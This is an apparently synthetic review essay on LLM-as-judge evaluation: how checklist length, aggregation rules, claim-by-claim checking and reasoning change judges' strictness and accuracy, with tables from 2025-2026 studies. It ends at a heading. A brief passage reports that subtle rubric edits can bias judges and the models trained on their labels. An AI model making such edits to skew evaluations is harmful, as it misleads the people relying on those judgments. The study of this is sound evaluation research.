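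The share of good work that passes a checklist depends on how much the items' failures overlap. If each of ten items fails 5% of good work, 95% still passes when they all fail the same outputs, but only half passes when each fails different ones. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the items' pass rates for each cloud system and compared the result with the verdicts from 12 versions of their security checklists. The prediction was within 2 percentage points of the share of correct reports that passed.

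An item fails good work either because the judge misreads the work or because the item asks for something that good work does not need. Let ε be the chance that the judge answers the item wrongly, and d the share of good outputs that lack what the item asks for. The share of good work that the item fails is then

f = d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε

As a judge improves, it misreads fewer outputs, and the share of good outputs it fails approaches the share that lack the feature the checklist item requires. If every good output has the feature, a perfect judge fails none of them. If 90% of good outputs lack it, a judge that misreads 10% of the time fails 82% of all good outputs and a perfect judge fails 90%, so the more capable judge does slightly more harm with the same item.

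Misreading alone can still make a judge too strict. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on single criteria for research reports, and Qwen3.5-9B had 88.1%. If each judge were equally accurate on met and unmet criteria and its errors were independent, Gemini would mark all ten items on a checklist as met for 58% of the reports that meet them all, and Qwen would do so for 28%.

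### Good advice that a correct report can omit

Asgari and colleagues could use their security reports to vary the content of the checklist items separately from their number. They used 24 correct reports and 48 with one planted flaw each: a missing finding, an invented one, a finding on the wrong resource or an exaggerated impact. For each cloud system, they wrote six questions by hand that covered the planted problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve per system from the inventory alone, in order of importance.

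Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every flawed report with both the hand-written checklist and the one Opus wrote. But it passed 95.8% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist and only 4.2% with Opus's. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gave similar results, passing between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklists and between 0% and 4.2% with the generated ones.

The generated questions sounded like good professional advice. For the system with the exposed payroll files, they included whether the report recommended closing public access, whether it noted missing safeguards against deletion, and whether it gave a remedy for every finding. A report only had to describe the two real problems accurately to be correct, so most correct reports failed several of these questions.

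Shortening the generated lists did not fix this. With only the four questions Opus picked as most important, Sonnet still passed just 20.8% of correct reports. But as the hand-written lists grew from two questions to four and then six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1% to 74.0% and then 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%.

With the hand-written questions, all three judges also caught every omission that they had mostly let through without a checklist. But the researchers knew which flaws they had planted when they wrote those questions. They later added one more weakness to each inventory and asked the judge about reports that did not mention it. With the hand-written lists, the judge caught none of these 12 omissions. With the checklist that Opus had revised after seeing labelled reports, it caught all 12, because that checklist included an open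 question about any other real weakness in the inventory. So a model can also write good items, and a person's items can miss flaws that the person did not foresee.

### Ten questions about answers that people had accepted

The security reports are artificial, so Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on 160 AI-written responses from the human-labelled dataset described in *RAGTruth* (2024). Each response answers a question from supplied passages or summarizes a news story. Two annotators had marked any hallucinations, meaning claims that the source does not support, and they agreed 91.8% of the time about whether a response had one. Half of the 160 responses had none.

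Opus wrote ten general questions about faithfulness, and Sonnet judged the responses with no list, the first three questions, the first six, or all ten. The researchers did the same with 146 summaries of conversations from another dataset, SummEdits. The table gives percentages, averaged over two runs:

| Dataset | Items | Good work passed | Flawed work caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
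| *RAGTruth* | None | 80.6 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| | 3 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| | 6 | 55.6 | 96.2 | 75.9 |
| | 10 | 41.2 | 95.0 | 68.1 |
| SummEdits | None | 91.1 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| | 3 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| | 6 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| | 10 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 80.2 |

On the first dataset, a three-item checklist raised balanced accuracy by 0.6 points, or about one more correct verdict in 160, which could easily be chance. A ten-item checklist lowered it by 16 points. In each run with the ten-item list, Sonnet failed at least 29 faithful responses that it had passed without a list, and it passed none of the faithful responses that it had failed without one.

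A client might accept some of this strictness if missed hallucinations do a lot of harm. With a ten-item list, the judge caught 6.9 points more of the hallucinated responses than it did with no list, but it also failed 39.4 points more of the faithful ones. If hallucinated and faithful responses are equally common, that tradeoff is worthwhile only when missing a hallucination does at least 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting a faithful response. Even then, the six-item list would be better, because the judge caught slightly more hallucinations with it and passed more faithful responses.

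A few items caused most of the wrongful failures, unlike in the example where ten items each fail 5%. One item ruled out conclusions that the source doesn't directly support, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Another ruled out merging information from different passages, and it failed 15 to 17. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some merging and inference, which the annotators had accepted.

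In one case, the question was why Oracle has two chief executives. The passages reported that its founder, Larry Ellison, had stepped down and that two people would share the job. A response that gave this as the reason failed two of the ten items, including the one about inferences, even though the annotators had marked it faithful. It is hard to see how anyone could answer the question without that inference.

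Some of the annotators' labels may be wrong, though. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled a large part of the dataset and report 1.68 times more responses with hallucinations than the original labels showed. Some "faithful” responses that failed the ten-item list may have deserved to fail. If a third of the 80 faithful responses really had hallucinations and the list caught all of them, about 27 of the 47 failures would be justified, but the list would still have failed 20 of the 53 truly faithful responses, or 38%. Missed hallucinations could explain much of the strictness, but probably not all of it.

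### Changing the rule instead of the items

A more forgiving aggregation rule can undo much of the strictness. If ten independent items each wrongly fail 5% of good work and an output may fail one of them, the share of good work that passes is

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91

Asgari and colleagues kept Sonnet's answers to the first checklists that Opus had drafted for the security reports, but let a report pass even if it had one "no". The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

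The same rule, allowing one failure, would work badly with a good checklist. On the hand-written list for the payroll system, the report that omitted the disabled logging failed only the question about logging, and the report with an exaggerated impact failed only the question about unsupported attacks. The original rule caught five of the six flawed reports on this system, but allowing one failure would have caught only one. Allowing a failure is useful when many items are unnecessary, but it lets serious flaws through when each item covers a different one.

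An all-must-pass rule can work well even with many items if failing one item is enough to fail the standard. Yu and colleagues built a detector that splits an answer into separate claims and flags the answer if any claim lacks support, which suits the task because one unsupported claim makes an answer unfaithful. On 408 relabelled responses, 84.5% of the answers it flagged had a hallucination, and it found 71.8% of the answers that had one.

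Another option is to give the judge the same criteria as one paragraph and ask for a single verdict. On the dataset of passages and news stories, this raised the share of faithful responses passed from 41.2% to 75.0%. Asgari and colleagues think that a judge reading the whole paragraph does not fail a good answer over one borderline inference. A higher pass rate doesn't prove that the judge is better, since a judge that passed everything would score 100%. On the security reports, the paragraph made almost no difference, and the judge still passed only 4.2% of correct reports when using the generated criteria. Those reports usually lacked several things that the criteria clearly required, so the judge had little reason to pass them even when it considered the criteria together.

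#### Why twenty items can beat seven

When a judge compares two responses, a needless requirement doesn't affect the result if both fail it, which may be why long lists do better in comparisons. Plain model-written rubrics made GPT-4o less accurate in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. The researchers then had a model split broad criteria into narrower ones, and removed duplicates and criteria that favored a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The average list grew from 7.4 items to about 20. With weights that kept overlapping items from counting twice, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%, compared with 55.6% without a rubric. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 64.8%.

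Their mathematics explains how extra items can help. Suppose each of m items leans toward the better response by an average amount μ, with random noise of variance σ² and a correlation ρ between the noise in any two items. If the items have equal weight, the upper limit on the judge's error rate falls as this ratio rises:

mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

If the items are uncorrelated, the ratio grows in proportion to their number. With a correlation of 0.2, going from 7 items to 20 raises it by only 31%, because the new items mostly repeat old ones. Items that favor the worse response lower the average lean and can make the judge less accurate. An added item in a weighted comparison is therefore one more vote, whereas under an all-must-pass rule it can fail a response by itself.

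#### False alarms in school software

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses separate judges to look for failures such as factual errors and excessive praise. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the company found these judges were flagging far too many responses. Over six months, the judges failed about 140,000 responses, and a second model did not confirm the problem in 94% of them.

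One rule failed any response with three praise phrases in a short span, including warm feedback that also gave students specific corrections. The team rewrote the rule so that the judge could treat the count as evidence for failing a response but not fail it on the count alone. They made similar changes to 11 of 21 rubrics, telling the judge to consider the whole response instead of failing it on any one listed item. They also chose a model for each judge and, in most cases, flagged a response only if it failed in all of several runs.

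False alarms on a test set fell by 99%, and the judges still caught all 570 severe failures prepared to test them. The team made the changes at the same time, so how much of the drop came from simpler checklists is unknown. They also tuned the judges on the same test set, so the improvement could be smaller on new material. Repeated runs can only remove errors that vary between runs, so they won't help when a judge enforces an unnecessary rule and fails the same good response every time.

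### Which items are worth having?

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of whether judges need checklists. It tested GPT-4o and seven smaller models with checklists that GPT-4o had generated in six ways. The judges answered each checklist question and then gave their own overall verdict, so one "no" did not automatically fail a response.

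The researchers had each judge evaluate the same item ten times without a checklist, then used a checklist only where those verdicts disagreed enough. This selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose the better of two responses, but no significant improvement when they scored a single response from 1 to 5.

Selective use makes sense if a judge's consistent verdicts are more often right, because adding a checklist to those would fix few errors and could spoil many good verdicts. The benefit of checklists did not depend consistently on model size. GPT-4o improved with all six types of checklist, as did the small Gemma-2-9B, while Gemma-2-27B and three other models showed no significant improvement with any. In the comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. The other two, GPT-4o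 and Qwen2.5-7B, each did worst with one particular type of checklist.

Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time and checked whether Qwen2.5-7B's scores moved closer to the human ones. Most of the helpful items they examined covered something stated in the request, such as a professional tone for an email. In checklists that had made the comparisons worse, 42% of the items were individually harmful, though usually only slightly.

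They also read the most harmful items and found that more than 85% were reasonable questions, many of which matched criteria that people had written. One explanation is that the human scores were unreliable. On the single-response task, the correlation between human raters was only 0.353 for easy requests and 0.519 for hard ones. The generated security questions suggest another explanation, that a reasonable question can still be stricter than the standard. In either case, reading an item is a poor way to tell whether it will help, so it has to be tested on work that the client has already accepted or rejected.

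### What happens when a model reviews its own checklist

Asgari and colleagues had Claude models look for gaps in a checklist to improve it, over four rounds and without seeing any labelled reports. The models started from either the hand-written checklist or the one Opus had revised using labels, and Sonnet judged the results.

| Reviewer | Correct reports passed, hand-written start | Unforeseen omissions caught, label-based start |
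|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |

The reviewers made the hand-written checklist too strict, mainly by adding questions about remedies. For the payroll system, Opus's final version included three questions that every correct report failed: whether it recommended closing public access, whether it mentioned logging on a second storage account, and whether it mentioned a minor safeguard.

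The label-based checklist got worse in the opposite way. Opus deleted the open question about other weaknesses from nearly every list, calling it "vague" in one note. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a fixed list of known weaknesses, so it no longer covered new ones. In both cases, the reviewers moved the checklist toward their own standards for a good report.

The share of correct reports passed fell from 97.2% to 72.2% even when Opus had to keep the number of questions fixed, so the number of questions was not the cause. When Opus could only delete or merge questions, neither security checklist got worse. The judge also became stricter on the human-labelled data. With one checklist that Opus had revised using the labels, the judge passed 71.4% of faithful responses. This fell to 46.4% after a single round of review, in which Opus removed an allowance for small errors that it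 had added to match the annotators.

The researchers divided responsibility for each failing verdict equally among the questions that had caused it, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. If two questions each fail a report, each gets half the credit or blame, because either is equally likely to be the first to fail it when the questions are added in random order. Across 12 sequences of revisions, the reviewers deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had each been the only question to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had contributed to failing a correct one.

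The tests Opus wrote did not reveal the problem. Opus wrote sample reports with intended verdicts, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round. But with the checklist, the judge passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. Opus had included remedies in the sample reports it meant to pass, so its tests used the same mistaken standard as its checklist.

Labelled examples are a better test, but they can also miss damage. In one trial, the researchers accepted a revision only if results on four of the cloud systems did not get noticeably worse. One of Sonnet's revisions changed no verdicts on those four, but on the other eight it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. A stricter safeguard protected questions that came from people or labels and blocked new questions that correct reports failed. With it, nine of ten revision sequences stayed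 within 5 points of their starting quality.

*When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested natural-seeming rubric edits that kept the original criteria. Across several datasets and models, these edits left benchmark performance intact but lowered judges' accuracy on the target domain by up to 27.9%. Models trained on data that judges labelled using the edited rubrics learned the same bias.

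### Do stronger judges suffer more?

On the security reports, a bad checklist did about the same harm with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so the harm did not grow with capability within that family. The three models differed much more when they scored reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only top scores could pass. Opus, the strongest model, was the least strict and passed 79.2% of correct reports, compared with 56.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Haiku.

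A judge's strictness depends on the task as well as the model. Peng and colleagues found that strong judges sometimes add requirements that a criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding transcripts, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Opus was strict about facts and formatting. Changing a judge's model can therefore change its strictness even if the rubric stays the same. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that the responses had not become worse.

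The best evidence that strictness harms stronger judges more comes from changing the judges' instructions rather than adding checklist items. Peng and colleagues told six judges to accept a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely. On coding transcripts, this raised the scores of the two weakest judges by 8.5 and 11.8 points and lowered the strongest judge's score by 9.2. The other three changed by between −4.6 and +2.8 points. A plausible reason for this apparent reversal is that the weak judges had been accepting partial evidence, while the strongest was less lenient to begin with. But the test used only about 170 coding items, and the pattern did not appear when the judges graded research reports.

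When checklists do harm, the more likely cause is a mismatch between the items, the aggregation rule and the client's standard. Such a mismatch can make a judge too strict at any level of capability, whereas the well-matched human rubrics in RubricBench helped strong judges a great deal. More capable judges misread less, so a long list of correct items should become safer as judges improve. An unnecessary item will still do harm, because a judge that follows instructions perfectly will reject every good output that lacks what the item requires.

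## Separate verdicts on each criterion or one overall verdict

An AI judge given a list of criteria can rule on each one separately or give one overall score. The judge in *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, answers yes or no to every item on a list, and the score is the share of yeses. The judge in an older benchmark, WildBench, also sees a checklist but gives a single score from 1 to 10. These are AI versions of analytic and holistic scoring, and research on human examiners has not settled which is better.

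A judge can give separate verdicts in one reply, as Prosa's does, or assess each criterion in a separate call. Some researchers also split the work being judged into claims and have the judge check each one. Studies of "decomposition" disagree partly because they test different methods.

### What splitting can gain and lose

A judge that must answer a question about logging cannot overlook it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, give two more reasons to have the judge grade each criterion in a separate call. Its view of one quality is less likely to affect its view of another, and people can see where it goes wrong. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash graded chatbot replies on six criteria, including length. It recognized 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy, a weakness that a single overall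 score would have hidden.

Separate verdicts are also useful as feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model write peer reviews of scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction, and a judge graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria. After one revision, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, or from 0.58 to 0.74 with a different model as the grader.

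Halo effects may be a weaker reason to ask for separate verdicts from AI judges than from people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much each rater's scores for different essay traits moved together without justification, in 12 AI judges and in human raters. On one set of student essays, the median AI judge scored 0.19 and the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median judge scored 0.37 and the humans scored 0.53 and 0.59. But an AI judge's verdict on one criterion can also change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this related problem rubric interference.

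Judging parts of an answer separately can also remove context. Suppose an answer about a painkiller starts with the usual adult dose and ends with a warning that people with kidney disease shouldn't take it. A judge that sees only the first sentence may call the answer dangerous. Showing the judge the whole answer solves this, but separate verdicts still don't show how far a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another.

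The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of using the same rubric to reward a medical model during training, either adding up a judge's verdicts on each criterion or asking the judge for one overall score. After 200 training steps, the model trained on separate verdicts scored 56.2 on the hard version of HealthBench, compared with 50.5 for the model trained on overall scores. But its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other model's. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on separate verdicts scored 3.8, and the model trained on overall scores scored 31.9.

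The developers suggest that an overall score stops rising when added detail no longer changes the judge's assessment, while separate scoring keeps rewarding every extra criterion the answer covers. They chose the overall score for their final training.

Changing the weights may not fix bad trade-offs. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compares several ways of weighting and grouping the same item verdicts and finds no consistent gain from any of them. But those weights did not come from people, and the weights Sun and colleagues learned from people's choices made a large difference.

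### Checking an answer's claims can miss what it leaves out

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. With one prompt, the judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference. With the other, it applied a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and gave one verdict without listing claims. Both prompts had the same inputs and about the same level of detail.

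Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI contains questions with long lists of correct answers. Zhang made partly supported candidates for both by keeping only the first half of the listed answers. The false answers came from TruthfulQA, and many were common misconceptions. The fully supported candidates were exact copies of the reference, and the judges accepted at least 94% of them with every prompt.

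On ASQA, one overall verdict was more accurate than claim-checking for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. On QAMPARI, it was more accurate by 1.75 to 7.0 points. On TruthfulQA, claim-checking was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.25 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the judges.

The partly supported answers account for nearly all of the gap on ASQA. For example, one question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until October 1928, but the candidate answer gave only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked the candidate's claims, it found no errors and rated the answer fully supported. With the overall rubric, it identified the missing date and rated the answer partly supported.

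Claim-checking measures precision, the share of the candidate's claims that the reference backs. Zhang's labels also depend on coverage, the share of the reference's claims that the candidate includes. If the reference has four facts and the candidate correctly gives two of them, then

precision = 2/2 = 100%

coverage = 2/4 = 50%

A judge can check both claims perfectly without ever coming across the two missing facts.

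Zhang therefore also had three of the judges list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the candidate. The table shows how many of the partly supported ASQA answers each judge recognized as such.

| Judge | Checking the answer's claims | One overall verdict | Checking for the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | Not tested |
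| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Claim-checking hurt the least accurate judges most. Compared with the overall rubric, the share of partial answers recognized fell by 30.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 33 for Gemini Flash Lite, but by 14.5 for Opus and 19 for Sonnet. The two Claude models seem to have noticed more omissions that weren't covered by their list of claims. The stronger judges compensated better for a poor method, which is the opposite of what would be expected from expertise reversal.

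Across all the ASQA answers, splitting the reference removed 83% of the errors that Opus, the strongest judge, made with the overall rubric, 76% of GPT-4.1's and 56% of Gemini's. It used 28% to 29% more tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Opus already had the reference and could presumably have compared it with the answer point by point without being told to, but it evidently did not do so fully. However, the prompt also clarified the standard by implying that every omission mattered.

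#### Was it the splitting or the wording?

The overall rubric includes completeness and the main claim-checking prompt does not, which could have explained the result. Zhang tested this on 50 ASQA answers. Adding completeness to the claim-checking prompt left Opus's accuracy at 78%, while Opus scored 88% to 94% with three versions of the overall rubric.

In another check, Zhang gave the judges the overall rubric but had them report their findings as lists of supported and unsupported claims. Opus scored 80% and GPT-4.1 scored 62%, close to their results with claim-checking (78% and 58%) and well below their results with the usual form (88% and 72%). Unlike the claim lists, the usual form had a space for missing points. These differences amount to only a few answers, but they suggest that the form a judge fills in can matter as much as the criteria it is given.

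Checking each claim works better than an overall rubric when an answer contains something false. For a TruthfulQA question about which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was the right side. Opus correctly rejected the candidate answer when it checked the claim directly, but called it partly supported when it used the overall rubric. Zhang suggests that checking each claim makes contradictions easier to notice. Both Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite benefited, so the advantage was not limited to the weakest judge.

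#### A client who doesn't mind omissions

Zhang's results depend on a strict standard, under which a correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as only partly supported. Zhang was more lenient when labelling 60 of the answers by hand. For example, Zhang accepted an answer that gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The reference also described how Congress had passed the amendment, but the question hadn't asked about that.

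Against these labels, claim-checking was the most accurate method for all three judges tested, and splitting the reference was the least accurate. The methods differed by at most four answers out of 60, and one person supplied all the labels, so these results cannot establish which method people generally prefer. But they show that the best method for the same judge and answers can change when the standard changes.

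Splitting the reference can also be too strict on ordinary answers. When Zhang used this method to test complete answers written by two Claude models, the three judges accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Some of the rejections were probably correct, because the answers omitted part of the reference.

### Does a weaker judge need more help?

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, with human raters. Both models are far behind today's best judges. The models scored school essays on traits such as ideas and organization, one trait per call. The researchers then expanded the rubrics with background and three scored essays, one good, one average and one poor.

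On the "ideas" trait in one set of essays, the edited rubric raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters from a Kendall's tau of 0.474 to 0.552, while Llama's stayed at 0.552. The table gives the average tau across the traits in each set.

| Essay set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
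| 6 | 0.575 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

Llama's agreement fell significantly on three of the five traits in set 1, did not change significantly in set 4, and rose significantly on two of the four traits in set 6. If weaker models simply needed more guidance, Llama should have gained more than GPT-4o, which was generally more capable.

The rule fits these results better if "weaker" means worse at this particular task. GPT-4o initially agreed with the human raters less than Llama did on all three sets, and it gained more on all three. With the edited rubrics, the two models were within 0.02 of each other. The examples may have taught GPT-4o a way of scoring close to the one Llama already used. Two models are too few to confirm this, but they do show that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether it needs examples.

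The essays can't show whether overall or separate scores are better, because the human scores came from two projects. One told its raters to ignore conventions such as spelling, and the other had its raters score them. Huynh and colleagues have a better comparison for instruction following, because the same experts rated each response from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about each instruction. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.536 on the overall ratings and 0.464 on the yes/no answers. Llama's was 0.470 and 0.445.

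This difference could arise because the judges gave graded probabilities, while the experts answered only yes or no. If tau compares individual answers, this mismatch limits it to about 0.71, even when a judge gives every item the experts marked yes a higher probability than every item they marked no.

The experts' own two sets of scores often disagreed. When the researchers ranked responses by the share of instructions the experts said each response had followed, the ranking's agreement with the experts' overall ratings was only about 0.54, presumably because some instructions mattered more than others. A judge that answered every yes/no question exactly as the experts did would therefore often disagree with them about which response was better overall.

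#### Full rubrics and short labels

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open models either the names of the qualities to score or a full description of each score level. They measured the models' agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones.

For a single overall score, the full description helped all five models. Agreement rose from 0.533 to 0.601 for Llama-3.1-70B, from 0.373 to 0.463 for the 8B model, and from 0.117 to 0.299 for GPT-OSS-120B. For separate trait scores, the short labels usually worked better. On English learners' essays scored on six traits, the full descriptions lowered the 70B model's agreement from 0.321 to 0.235. On a second set scored on three traits, they lowered all five models' agreement.

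Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits give the model too many competing requirements. The descriptions also made the 70B model harsher, and it already scored these essays lower than people did. The overall and separate scores come from different datasets, so the study cannot show that overall scoring is better. The results suggest, however, that more text can help with one kind of scoring and hurt with the other.

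Model size did not explain these results. The 70B model agreed with people more than the 405B model did on every dataset, with or without the full descriptions. For overall scores, GPT-OSS-120B gained the most from the full descriptions, and the 70B model, which already had the highest agreement without them, gained the least.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested their own advice to use a separate call for each criterion. They gave three inexpensive recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) nine sets of human-graded work. Each model judged the work one criterion at a time, and then with the whole rubric in view. The criteria were the same both times, and the model gave a verdict on each one.

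Of 27 comparisons, four showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, 16 showed differences small enough to count as ties, and seven were inconclusive. Seeing the whole rubric raised accuracy on English learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of assistant replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the two gains on essays were the clearest results.

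Even on the essays, the whole rubric did not improve accuracy on every trait. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Part of the overall gain came from less severe grading, as Luna's scores went from an average of 1.28 levels too low to 1.05 levels too low.

Accuracy was similar, but the verdicts were not identical. Luna changed 24.3% of its verdicts when it was given the whole rubric. It also changed 13.8% when the researchers repeated the whole-rubric run on a sample of the work, so roughly half of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. The other changes seem to have been right about as often as wrong.

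Separate calls also cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. For these models, a client would pay more without a reliable gain in accuracy, though separate calls may still be worthwhile for work where a test shows that they help.

#### Older and smaller judges

Weaker judges have more trouble answering several questions at once. When Huynh and colleagues put all the yes/no questions about a response into one call, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.464 to 0.167 and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.166. Both models answered yes too often. On essays, separate calls improved Llama's agreement on 12 of 13 traits but GPT-4o's on only eight.

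*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The effect was generally larger for Qwen2.5-3B than for GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model also became more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found a similar pattern when they put 25 pieces of work in one prompt. On two tasks, changing which pieces appeared together changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% of those from models with 14 to 32 billion. This barely affected how well the smaller models separated good work from bad overall, but a student's grade could still depend on whose work was in the same batch.

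These studies suggest that separate calls become less useful as judges improve, because a better judge can keep several criteria separate without help. The evidence is indirect, since the older and newer models judged different work. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested three higher-priced models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only with one criterion per call, so those results can't show whether separate calls matter less for stronger judges. The expensive models were also not reliably more accurate than the cheap ones, with a median difference of half a point, and two of them were older than the cheap models from the same companies.

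### What predicts which method works better

So far, the type of task predicts the better method more reliably than the judge's capability does. The four judges in Zhang's experiment differed widely in accuracy. But for all four, the overall rubric beat claim-checking on the two datasets with incomplete answers, and claim-checking was at least slightly ahead on misconceptions.

The best way to judge work seems to depend most on whether it can fail by leaving something out. If it can, the judge needs a list of what the answer should contain, and a list of the answer's claims isn't enough. Even a very capable judge would pass the payroll report in the experiment by Asgari and colleagues if it checked only the report's claims, because they were all true. If the main risk is a false statement, checking the answer's claims one by one is reasonable.

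Separate verdicts suit a client who will reject work for any one serious fault. If strengths can make up for faults, as they may have in the experts' ratings of instruction following, a judge that sees the criteria but gives one overall verdict may come closer to what the client wants, unless the client can supply weights for combining separate verdicts.

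## Step-by-step instructions and longer prompts

Prompts for AI judges often include instructions on how to think as well as what to look for. A prompt for the payroll report might include a general instruction to reason carefully before answering, or a list of steps to follow in order.

Many current models reason at length by default, and users can often adjust how much, so asking them to reason is probably redundant. Prescribing the steps may still make a difference, because it also determines what the judge checks and in what order. The steps can add a check that the judge would have skipped, as the ECG checklist did for the cardiology fellows, or impose a worse order than the judge would have chosen.

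AI companies' advice in 2025 was similar. In its guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI told users they did not need to ask for step-by-step thinking. In its own guide, Anthropic suggested starting with general instructions and adding detailed steps if the results were poor. Both still recommended that users state clearly what result they want. This is practical advice for all kinds of tasks, though, not a measurement of how well models judge.

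### Switching reasoning on in small judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, using the same prompt with reasoning switched on and off. The judges chose the better of two responses in a benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over the four sections.

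| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 10.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% | 10.3 | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 10.6 | 51% |

Reasoning raised all three judges' scores by about 10 points. The larger judges made fewer errors without it, so the share of errors it removed grew with model size. Within this range, a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit much from reasoning. Even with reasoning on, the smallest model scored 46.6% on difficult chat, below the 50% expected from guessing.

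Reasoning also took less computation than giving the judge examples. It used less than twice as much as the plain prompt, while seven graded examples used about eight times as much and raised the 4B model's average by 4.5 points.

Safety was the exception, because there a rubric helped more than reasoning did. The 4B model scored 84.2% on safety with neither, 87.7% with reasoning alone, and 95.3% with a rubric alone. For the 1.7B model, reasoning made almost no difference (71.6% and 71.7%), while the rubric raised accuracy to 84.5%. The rubrics described what a good refusal contains and penalized both hedging and refusing harmless requests. As with the safety requests in *RubricBench*, the judge needed the operator's policy, which it could not work out by thinking longer. On the reasoning section, reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%, while the rubric raised it to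 only 78.5%.

### Asking a judge to explain itself first

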